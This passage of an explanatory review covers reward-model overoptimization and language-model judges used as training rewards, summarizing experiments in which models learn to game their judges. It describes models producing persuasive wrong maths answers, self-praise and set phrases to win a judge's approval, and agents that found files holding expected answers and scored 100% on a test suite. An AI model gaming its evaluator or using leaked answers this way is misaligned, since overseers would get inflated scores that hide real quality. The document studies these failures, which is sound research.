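Developers often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the reward, to keep the model close to the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve quality at any given distance from the starting model. It made the model settle earlier, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

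They also calculated, without testing it, what would happen if developers retrained the proxy on fresh labels along the way. Suppose *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, with the same *a* and *b* every time. Adding up the *k* gains gives

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*),

so the retraining is worth an extra *b* · *d* · log *k*. A developer who trains against the same unchanging judge gets none of this benefit.

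The experiment's main weakness is its gold standard. The gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so any fault they shared would have counted as quality. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their setup leaves out another source of error, the gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later work changed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimization (DPO), even though DPO has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. In place of the gold score, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the ones in the dataset.

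When training allowed the models to move far from their starting point, most did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence. A curve quadratic in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-*n* sampling, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the results do not favor either of the two. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline, which suggests the models were exploiting other features too.

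Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in the data. Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and many models can fit the same pairs equally well. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B once and B over A once, and never judge answer C. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), any model that makes A and B equally likely then fits the data as well as possible, even if it almost always answers C.

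Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the effect of the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no tidy formula. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

If optimization works like choosing the best of many random answers, and the quality of those answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then moving the model *K* nats of KL divergence from the original can improve quality by at most σ√(2*K*) on average. The proxy sets a second limit, because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different answers and carry no information about the rest. The lower of the two limits applies. A developer should therefore let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the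 number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. The best achievable gold score followed √(log *M*) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy (1 is a perfect fit). Plain log *M* fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √*M* reached only 0.803. Returns clearly diminish strongly, though the exact formula is less certain. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from the bottom of the range to the top, raises √(log *M*) by only 40%.

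The study used best-of-*n* sampling and reweighted existing answers to imitate reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual training of the language model to future work.

### Why a leaderboard hides the fall

Gao and colleagues could see quality fall because they had two scores for every answer, whereas a leaderboard has only one. If the benchmark's judge also supplied the training reward, the leaderboard shows the proxy column of the table, and a developer who went from 100 answers to 60,000 would report a large improvement. In the three-part identity, objective leakage would grow while real improvement shrank.

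Contamination with leaked test questions also fits Goodhart's law, but it is easier to expose. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of the law, in which the score on a limited sample stands in for general performance. A second score on new prompts can expose this overfitting, but not leaked judging preferences.

Rescoring the answers with a different judge that has similar preferences reveals only part of the inflation in the score. Suppose, in another invented example, that training lowers the true quality of a model's answers by 1 point. It also changes their style in ways that add 5 points to the score from every judge in one model family, and a further 3 points to the score from the particular judge used in training. The score from the training judge rises by 7 points and the score from another judge in the family rises by 4, although the answers have become worse.

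The summarization experiment did the opposite. It trained models on human preferences and used GPT-4 to grade the models' summaries. Because GPT-4's preferences had not been used in training, its win rates could show the fall in quality.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) came close to directly testing whether over-optimization can go undetected. The researchers trained reward models on preferences from different sources and optimized a 7-billion-parameter chatbot against them. When crowdworkers supplied the preferences and graded the results, the win rate rose and then fell. When GPT-4, with a single fixed prompt, did both jobs, the win rate did not fall. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 sampling much higher than reinforcement learning, whereas the crowdworkers favored reinforcement learning. The paper warns that a developer who relied on GPT-4 in this setup would wrongly conclude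 that optimization could safely continue much longer.

The crowdworkers also did both jobs and the fall still showed clearly, so using one source for both can't be the whole explanation. Dubois and colleagues attribute the absence of a fall with GPT-4 to its consistency. Its verdicts differed from the majority of its other verdicts 10% of the time, against 35% for the humans, and its cleaner labels probably produced a more accurate reward model. When they used 13 different simulated graders and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the fall came back.

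The two results are compatible if we separate two gaps. The first is between the reward model and the judge whose labels it was trained on. Having the judge grade the answers can reveal this gap, and consistent labels make it smaller. The second is between the judge and people, and that judge's verdicts cannot reveal it. A developer who uses the judge's own score as the reward eliminates the first gap, and any overoptimization that remains won't show up on that judge's benchmark.

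The crowdworkers also graded one version of the chatbot that had trained on GPT-4's preferences. It beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 50% of comparisons, up from 44% before this training. The version trained on human preferences reached 55%. Training on GPT-4's preferences had therefore improved the chatbot in a way that people valued. But the crowdworkers did not grade later stages of the same training, so we don't know whether they would have seen a decline that GPT-4 missed. The crowdworkers, too, preferred longer answers. Best-of-16 sampling against the reward model raised the average answer length from 278 characters to 570.

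### Where the comparison is loose

Much of the training that leaks a judge's preferences does not optimise the judge's score. In the main experiments of *Preference Leakage*, students imitated answers that the judge had written, and training did not score the students' own answers. Best-of-*n* sampling optimises the score more strongly as *n* grows, but imitation has no equivalent setting. A perfect imitator would get the same score from the judge as the judge's own answers, so we should expect this training to give a roughly fixed advantage rather than a proxy score that rises without limit.

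*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) reports something like overoptimisation when one model is trained to imitate another. The researchers trained a teacher on the outputs of an "oracle" model, which stood for the truth, and then trained a student on the teacher. When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher, which served as the proxy, while moving away from the oracle. The problem disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new answers during training, which the researchers attribute mainly to the variety of the data. However, the student saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, while a developer who buys answers from a commercial model usually sees only the text.

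On-policy distillation is closer to reinforcement learning than some other forms of distillation, because the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities serve as the reward. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one pairing of teacher and student in which the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points. In another, the teacher rated overlong, repetitive answers highest, and the student learned to produce these instead of learning to reason as the teacher did. Using fresh answers from the student did not prevent this, because the teacher's ratings were a bad guide to quality.

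A developer can also optimise against the judge without using it in training. Training models on many mixtures of imitation data and keeping the one with the best Arena-Hard score is a kind of best-of-*n* sampling over whole models. With a dozen candidates the optimisation pressure is mild, but it builds up over successive releases.

The judge also differs from the proxies in these experiments. A benchmark judge is usually a large general-purpose model with a page of instructions, whereas Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had 3 billion parameters and a single task. Larger proxies were harder to exploit, so a strong judge may also take more optimisation to exploit. But the proxies were trained to copy the gold standard, and they erred partly because they had seen too few examples. A judge's bias towards its own model family's style has a different cause, and collecting more of its verdicts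 does not correct it.

A developer cannot use the published curves to decide when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to one family of reward models, and nobody knows the values for a judge such as GPT-4.1. The rule from Aouad and colleagues requires the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, and a judge that works from written instructions has no such number.

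## What happens when a judge's score is the training reward?

Gao and colleagues optimized answers against small, single-purpose reward models. In 2026, several groups trained chatbots on a language-model judge's scores and tracked true quality with a second measure not used in training. The second measure was a stronger model, a panel of judges or, in mathematics, a program that checks the answer.

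### Judges that imitate a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b as their gold standard. This open OpenAI model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores.

Some of these small judges learned only to predict the mark. Others, the reasoning judges, first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its marks. They then went through reinforcement learning, where a predicted mark *ŝ* earned more the closer it came to the gold mark *s*:

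reward = (81 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²) / 81.

The largest possible error is 9 marks, or 81 when squared, so the reward runs from 0 for the worst guess to 1 for an exact match.

The small judges then supplied the reward for training three chatbots: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not trained on. During training, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 further prompts.

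Training against judges without reasoning produced the classic overoptimization curve. Most chatbots eventually got the top mark of 9 from their training judge, while their marks from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell sharply. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest did not prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

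Training with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters gave a very different result. The chatbots' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and did not fall afterwards, so these judges had solved the problem by the experiment's own standard.

Testing the judges on existing answers would not have predicted this fall. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement, slightly above the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9. Giving the larger judge a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7, but the chatbot trained on its scores still showed the fall.

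The difference seems to depend on how much a judge had learned about gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only on its marks, not its written reasoning, produced the usual fall. Judges trained on very short reasoning, about 43 tokens per verdict, did worse than those trained on about 980. An ordinary Qwen3 4B that reasoned but had not been trained on gpt-oss-120b's verdicts improved the chatbots' gold-standard scores only a little.

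Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs of the trained Llama model and found that it consistently earned high scores from the judge without doing what the user had asked. The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to manipulate the score, and several stricter versions did not help. The gold-standard score was itself a proxy for answer quality, and the researchers discovered this only by reading the answers.

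### The same model on Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained Llama model on Arena-Hard v2.0 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The prompts came from a different source, and GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, whereas the training judge had scored them one at a time. The researchers also tested a second Llama model, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge that compared the eight answers to each prompt with one another. Each answer's reward was its share of wins.

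| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the marking judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

These scores include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the model trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, ahead of all 28 models in the comparison. Such scores are implausible as a measure of ability when compared with those of Nemotron, a model from the same Llama generation with almost nine times as many parameters.

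This is objective leakage, although the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, had no role in the training. The Llama model learned to produce what a small Qwen3 judge rewards. That judge had learned its verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-4.1 has some of the same weaknesses, so the Llama model could score well on Arena-Hard without having seen GPT-4.1's verdicts. Leaked questions are a poor explanation for the gain, because a model that had memorized good answers would have given them. If the answers do not do the task, almost the whole gain belongs to the second part of the three-part identity.

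Only the Llama model transferred this well. The two Qwen chatbots scored lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. The gold standard and the benchmark judge both come from OpenAI, so the shared weakness could be specific to that company's models. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, because its versioning is clearer. A second run with Gemini would have shown whether the effect extends to another company's judge.

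### Mathematics with a judge as the only reward

School mathematics problems are less varied than those in Arena-Hard, but they have known correct answers, which provide a check that persuasive wording cannot influence. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 5,473 problems from GSM8K. The judge received the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward was the judge's confidence in "yes". Wang paired the models with different judges in 12 combinations and tested the models on 200 other problems.

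| Model and judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, OLMo 2 1B judge | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B model, Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B model, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B model, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B model, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B model, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

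Averaged over its runs, no combination raised accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage, and Wang could not distinguish gains that small from chance. The accepted errors look like ordinary student mistakes. In one solution, every step is right until the last, which gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Flat accuracy is evidence against the judge only if a better reward would have raised it. Wang therefore repeated the training with a program that rewarded correct answers. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B model gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may have been unable to learn more in 150 steps. The rise in acceptance from 57% to 91% came from this smaller model, so the 1.5B model is the fairer comparison. Its acceptance by the 3B judge rose from 69% to 90% while its accuracy stayed about the same. The control had only two runs per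 model, so the size of these gains is uncertain too.

A developer watching the training problems could have missed all this, because the 1.5B model's accuracy on them rose from 51% to 74% with the 3B judge. The model samples its answers with some randomness during training, and Wang found that most of the early rise came from the samples settling on the answer the model would already have given without randomness. The same thing happened early on when the model was rewarded for correct answers, so this pattern is not itself a sign of exploitation.

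In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used a model as its own judge. Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K training problem and judged them without a reference answer. It then trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers to the test problems, up from 72%, while its accuracy on those problems stayed at about 20%. DPO by itself offers little protection when the training pairs come from the model's own answers, despite its low leakage score in *Preference Leakage*.

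The 20% is artificially low, because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The reason for doing so follows from a short calculation. Let *a* be the share of correct answers, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers, which exceeds the true share by

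gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*.

A judge can overrate a model only on answers that are wrong. If the model is 20% accurate, the gap between the judge's score and the model's accuracy can reach 80 points, and training brought it to about 74. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems. That left room for a gap of 16 points, and a single training run produced a gap of about 9 points.

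Judges that were not used in training also accepted more of the new errors. Zhou gave the 4B model's wrong answers, from before and after the second round, to judges from other families. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the earlier ones and 57% of the later ones, and Google's Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% and then 92%. Qwen3 14B, a larger model from the same family as the 4B model, went from 57% to 77%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree still let through 55% of the later wrong answers in the most favorable run. The model had largely learned to give wrong answers that language models in general accept.

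Answers that fool one judge do not always fool another, though. Wang tested the answers that had fooled the Qwen judges on a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked, and those that had fooled the larger ones partly worked. Zhou also repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma 3 12B. In three of five runs the judge's score rose while accuracy did not, and in the other two the score did not rise.

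### Judges with a known bias

In the mathematics experiments, nobody knew beforehand which errors a judge would let through. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built the bias in. Their setup, CHERRL, uses two copies of Qwen3.5-27B. One marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. The other only checks for one irrelevant feature, and its verdict *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The model trains on the sum:

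reward = rubric mark + 0.5 · *b*.

Because the program records the rubric mark and the bonus separately, the researchers can see when the model starts to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. They tried giving the bonus for four features, which were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3 4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, health questions from HealthBench and instructions to follow. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric mark stalled or fell.

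The trained models then took HealthBench, IFBench (a test of following exact instructions) and Arena-Hard.

| Reward during training | HealthBench, after health prompts | Arena-Hard, after health prompts | IFBench, after instruction prompts | Arena-Hard, after instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Rubric only | 47.4 | 10.6 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
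| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 | – | – |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | – | – | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The health model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. With a bonus for self-praise, the same training lowered the score to 36.1, below that of the untrained model. The word and blessing bonuses removed only part of the gain from training.

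Most of this barely affected Arena-Hard scores. After the instruction training, the self-praising model scored almost 10 points lower on IFBench than the model trained on the rubric alone, but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same habits, which would offset the damage. Chance is a simpler possible explanation for most of the Arena-Hard differences, because a model that wins about 10% of comparisons on 500 prompts has a margin of error of two to three points. All the evidence also comes from one 4-billion-parameter model.

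Real rubrics can have a similar bias without anyone planting it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini, a weak judge, scored one version during training, and gpt-oss-120b scored another. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results with the same rubrics.

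Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, which neither model had trained on, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

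A better judge may not be enough if the rubric is lopsided. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the medical model trained by gpt-oss-120b with its starting model. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. The model had learned to satisfy the rubric, and any judge applying that rubric would have rewarded it. Each setting had a single training run, and no people took part in this comparison.

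### Tuning a prompt instead of a model

Developers can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. Many run a loop in which one language model rewrites another's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the highest-scoring version is kept. This optimizes the instructions for the judge's score, like best-of-*n* sampling over prompts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review and code assessment. In one case the objective leaked. The judge compared an agent's explanation of a legal defect with a human reviewer's, and the optimizer rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with set phrases full of words the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. In another case the test leaked, because agents with access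 to files found old results that contained the expected answers. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contracts, compared with 68.1% for the same agent without that access. The percentages are rough because this is one engineer's field report, with suites of 9 to 100 cases and mostly single runs.

Prompts tuned to one judge can also work well with another. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tuned prompts for legal questions against a lenient judge and a strict one. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge transferred better to the strict judge than strict-tuned prompts did to the lenient one, and sometimes beat prompts tuned on the strict judge itself. The transferred prompts may have produced better legal answers or appealed to a preference both judges share, and judges' verdicts alone are not enough to determine which.

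Selecting among answers by a judge's score has the same effect. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and pick the one it judged best. With one program per problem, 27% passed hidden tests, and the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher. With 16 to choose from, only 29% of the chosen programs passed, and the judge's pass rate was 59 points higher.

### Which weakness a model finds first

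A judge may have many weaknesses, and a model will exploit only some of them. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if the model already produces it now and then and the judge rewards it when it appears. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. If the model writes *N* answers per training step, a share *p* of them contains a certain flaw, and the judge accepts that flaw with probability *f*, then the flaw earns on average

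exposure = *N* · *p* · *f*

rewards per step. The flaw with the highest exposure should take over first.

If a model generates 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in 1% of them and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, meaning that about 2.3 flawed answers per step get past the judge on average. A flaw that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. The model should learn the second flaw sooner, although a developer who only tested the judge would worry about the first.

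To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed to control both factors. They took 14 known kinds of answer that contain no solution and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them on mathematics problems. Unlike the judges in the GSM8K experiments, these had the correct answer for comparison. The chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B, wrote answers without a solution by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 cases, so the researchers mixed them into its fine-tuning data in different proportions before reinforcement learning began.

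Of the 36 main runs, 12 ended in exploitation, and in all 12 the first flaw to take over was the one with the highest exposure. Using the judge's error rate alone would have predicted the right flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and using the model's own tendency alone in 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the single factors gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. Exposure predicts only the first takeover. Once one flaw fills most of the answers, another that the judge accepts more often can displace it.

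A judge's general accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would be exploited. One judge that had been fine-tuned to check mathematics got 97.9% on ordinary answers but was exploited on hard problems in all three runs, while the model it was built from got 93.3% and was exploited in one. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, judges better at telling right from wrong were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations. The two results concern different kinds of answers. Wang's judges were fooled by ordinary wrong solutions, which a test of general accuracy covers, whereas the empty answers hardly ever appear in such a test. Exploitation also varied by model family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training led the Qwen judge to accept about 37% of the wrong answers it would previously have rejected, the Llama judge 67% and the OLMo judge 85%.

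Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The cause is the way this kind of training compares each answer with the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*)).

The judges that were exploited initially accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of nearly 2 on hard problems, compared with about 0.7 on easy ones. Training reinforces an empty answer much more strongly when a judge accepts it on a hard problem, because it is often one of the few successes in its group.

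Other results agree. Zhou ranks settings by multiplying the share of a model's answers that are wrong by the share of those wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is the same product applied to errors in general. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task where the true reward is known exactly. A checker that accepted answers too readily lowered the model's true reward in every repeat of the experiment, though not always by a significant amount. In CHERRL, the model found a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, though this pattern is based on only six runs. Features about as common in good answers as in bad ones took over after roughly 70 to 120 steps, while self-praise, which was rarer in good answers, took more than 450.

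It is unclear how widely the exposure rule applies. It comes from one small model and 14 flaws that researchers had already catalogued and planted through fine-tuning data. A developer could estimate both factors for a judge such as GPT-4.1 by sampling answers and paying for verdicts, but only for flaws somebody has thought to look for. The behavior that raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score increased sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps of training, and a check of the starting model might well have found no trace of it.

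## When is pleasing the judge a real improvement?

Training a model on a judge's scores can lead it to give wrong answers and empty self-praise. But judges also reward answers that are accurate, clearly explained and responsive to the request, and a model that learns to give such answers has improved.

One could argue that learning a judge's preferences doesn't count as a leak. Benchmark designers choose judges that agree with people, so a model that learns a judge's preferences also learns many human ones, which is the purpose of preference training. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with one another, and Arena-Hard's ranking of existing models closely follows Chatbot Arena's. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers also liked a chatbot better after it was trained on GPT-4's preferences.

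In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced human voters with Llama 3 70B, which compared answers from the model in training, a version of Mistral 7B, with answers from three other chatbots. When the Mistral model lost, the researchers fine-tuned it on the winner's answer. They then used winning and losing answers as preference pairs, first for DPO and then to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times.

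The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.2% to 34.2%. Its average on four tests with answer keys (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA) also rose, from 57.75 to 68.08. The researchers had removed training instructions that closely resembled questions in these benchmarks, which makes leaked questions a less likely explanation. GPT-4's stylistic preferences cannot raise a multiple-choice score, so the model had improved in some ways that did not depend on the judge.

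### Is self-preference deserved?

Some of a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions all had checkable answers and came from MMLU, the programming test MBPP+, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

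Models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. When exactly one of two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct 96.6% of the time on MATH500. On the other two tests, the largest judges were correct 81% to 89% of the time when they chose their own answers in such pairs.

On MATH500, when the same model's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because Qwen2.5-72B rarely failed a problem that the other model had solved.

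Choosing a wrong answer of one's own isn't necessarily favoritism, since a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to grade it. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They then calculated

Δ*s* = *s*(judge's own inferior answer) − *s*(another model's inferior answer),

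where *s* is the probability that the judge prefers the answer to the same, better alternative. Only a positive difference is evidence of self-preference.

This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the bias that earlier methods measured. It reversed the result for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

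The control removed 99% of the bias on MATH500 but 79% on AlpacaEval, where the questions are open-ended. The AlpacaEval figure is less certain, because three other language models decided which answers were better. The two studies also had different results when judges reasoned before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges favored their own wrong answers less, but with the control in place Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen judges got worse.

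These results partly support the objection, since a student model that imitates a strong judge's answers is usually imitating good ones. But the judge's mistakes can still do harm, because training rewards any persuasive wrong answer the judge accepts, whether or not the judge favors its own answers.

### Agreement on other models

A judge's agreement with people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is measured on existing models, most of them not tuned to that judge. The agreement figures can be badly misleading for a model trained on a judge's scores, as with the Llama model that nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on Arena-Hard.

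Even without such training, a judge's agreement with human raters can fail for new models. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a short-story judge built from several Llama and Qwen models. The researchers had chosen and prompted these models to match human ratings of an older set of 97 stories, and reached a correlation of 0.644. They then compared stories from newer models that reason before answering with stories from models that do not.

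| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The columns count different things, so the gap between them somewhat overstates the disagreement. A judge that reliably detected a slight advantage could pick the same model every time while readers' votes split 55 to 45. This doesn't explain the DeepSeek pairs well, because readers tended to prefer the other model. But seven readers are too few to rule out a small advantage for R1.

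High agreement on rankings can also coexist with frequent errors on single answers. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 300 of 500 prompts, and a judge reverses 30% of their verdicts at random. The judge will prefer A on about

300 × 0.7 + 200 × 0.3 = 270

prompts, and will rank A first about 97% of the time. If people prefer A on only 255 prompts, the expected count falls to 252 and the judge's ranking is little better than a coin toss.

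Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in practice when they compared judges' rankings of 18 models with Chatbot Arena's in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. The best judges had correlations above 0.9 across all 18 models, but almost all did much worse on models of similar strength. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval's questions, agreement fell by 25 points for models whose Arena ratings were about 40 points apart, a gap at which people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time. The researchers had already excluded pairs that they could not rank from human votes. Developers often need to rank similar models, because they use judges to compare versions of one model.

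Real judges make systematic errors. A bias towards long answers barely affects the ranking of models that write at similar length, but it inflates the rank of a model that has learned to exploit it.

### Style and substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined what drives an Arena-Hard verdict. They changed the instructions so that the judge rated completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as giving an overall preference. The models under test were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B with different fine-tuning. Across four judges, the average correlation between a model's overall score and its style score was 0.999, compared with 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

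These correlations do not prove that style decided the verdicts. A judge's overall preference for an answer may raise all the marks it gives that answer, and models that write well may also make fewer mistakes. The researchers therefore altered the answers of the top-scoring Llama model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
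| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The small penalty for errors is worrying, but comparing it with the penalty for sarcasm isn't quite fair. An obnoxious tone affects every sentence of a long answer, while one false statement can leave most of it intact. People might also have penalized the sarcasm heavily, but Feuer and colleagues did not ask anyone to grade the altered answers.

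Their training results are harder to dismiss. They used 19 existing tests with known answers to check models before and after preference training. One Llama 3 8B model had been fine-tuned on Magpie, a large set of instructions and answers. Further training with DPO raised its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8. On the 19 tests, world knowledge fell by 1.8 points, instruction following rose by 1.9 (within the margin of error), and safety rose by 5.0. The judge's preferences could have leaked through the training labels, because GPT-4 labeled the DPO data, UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard.

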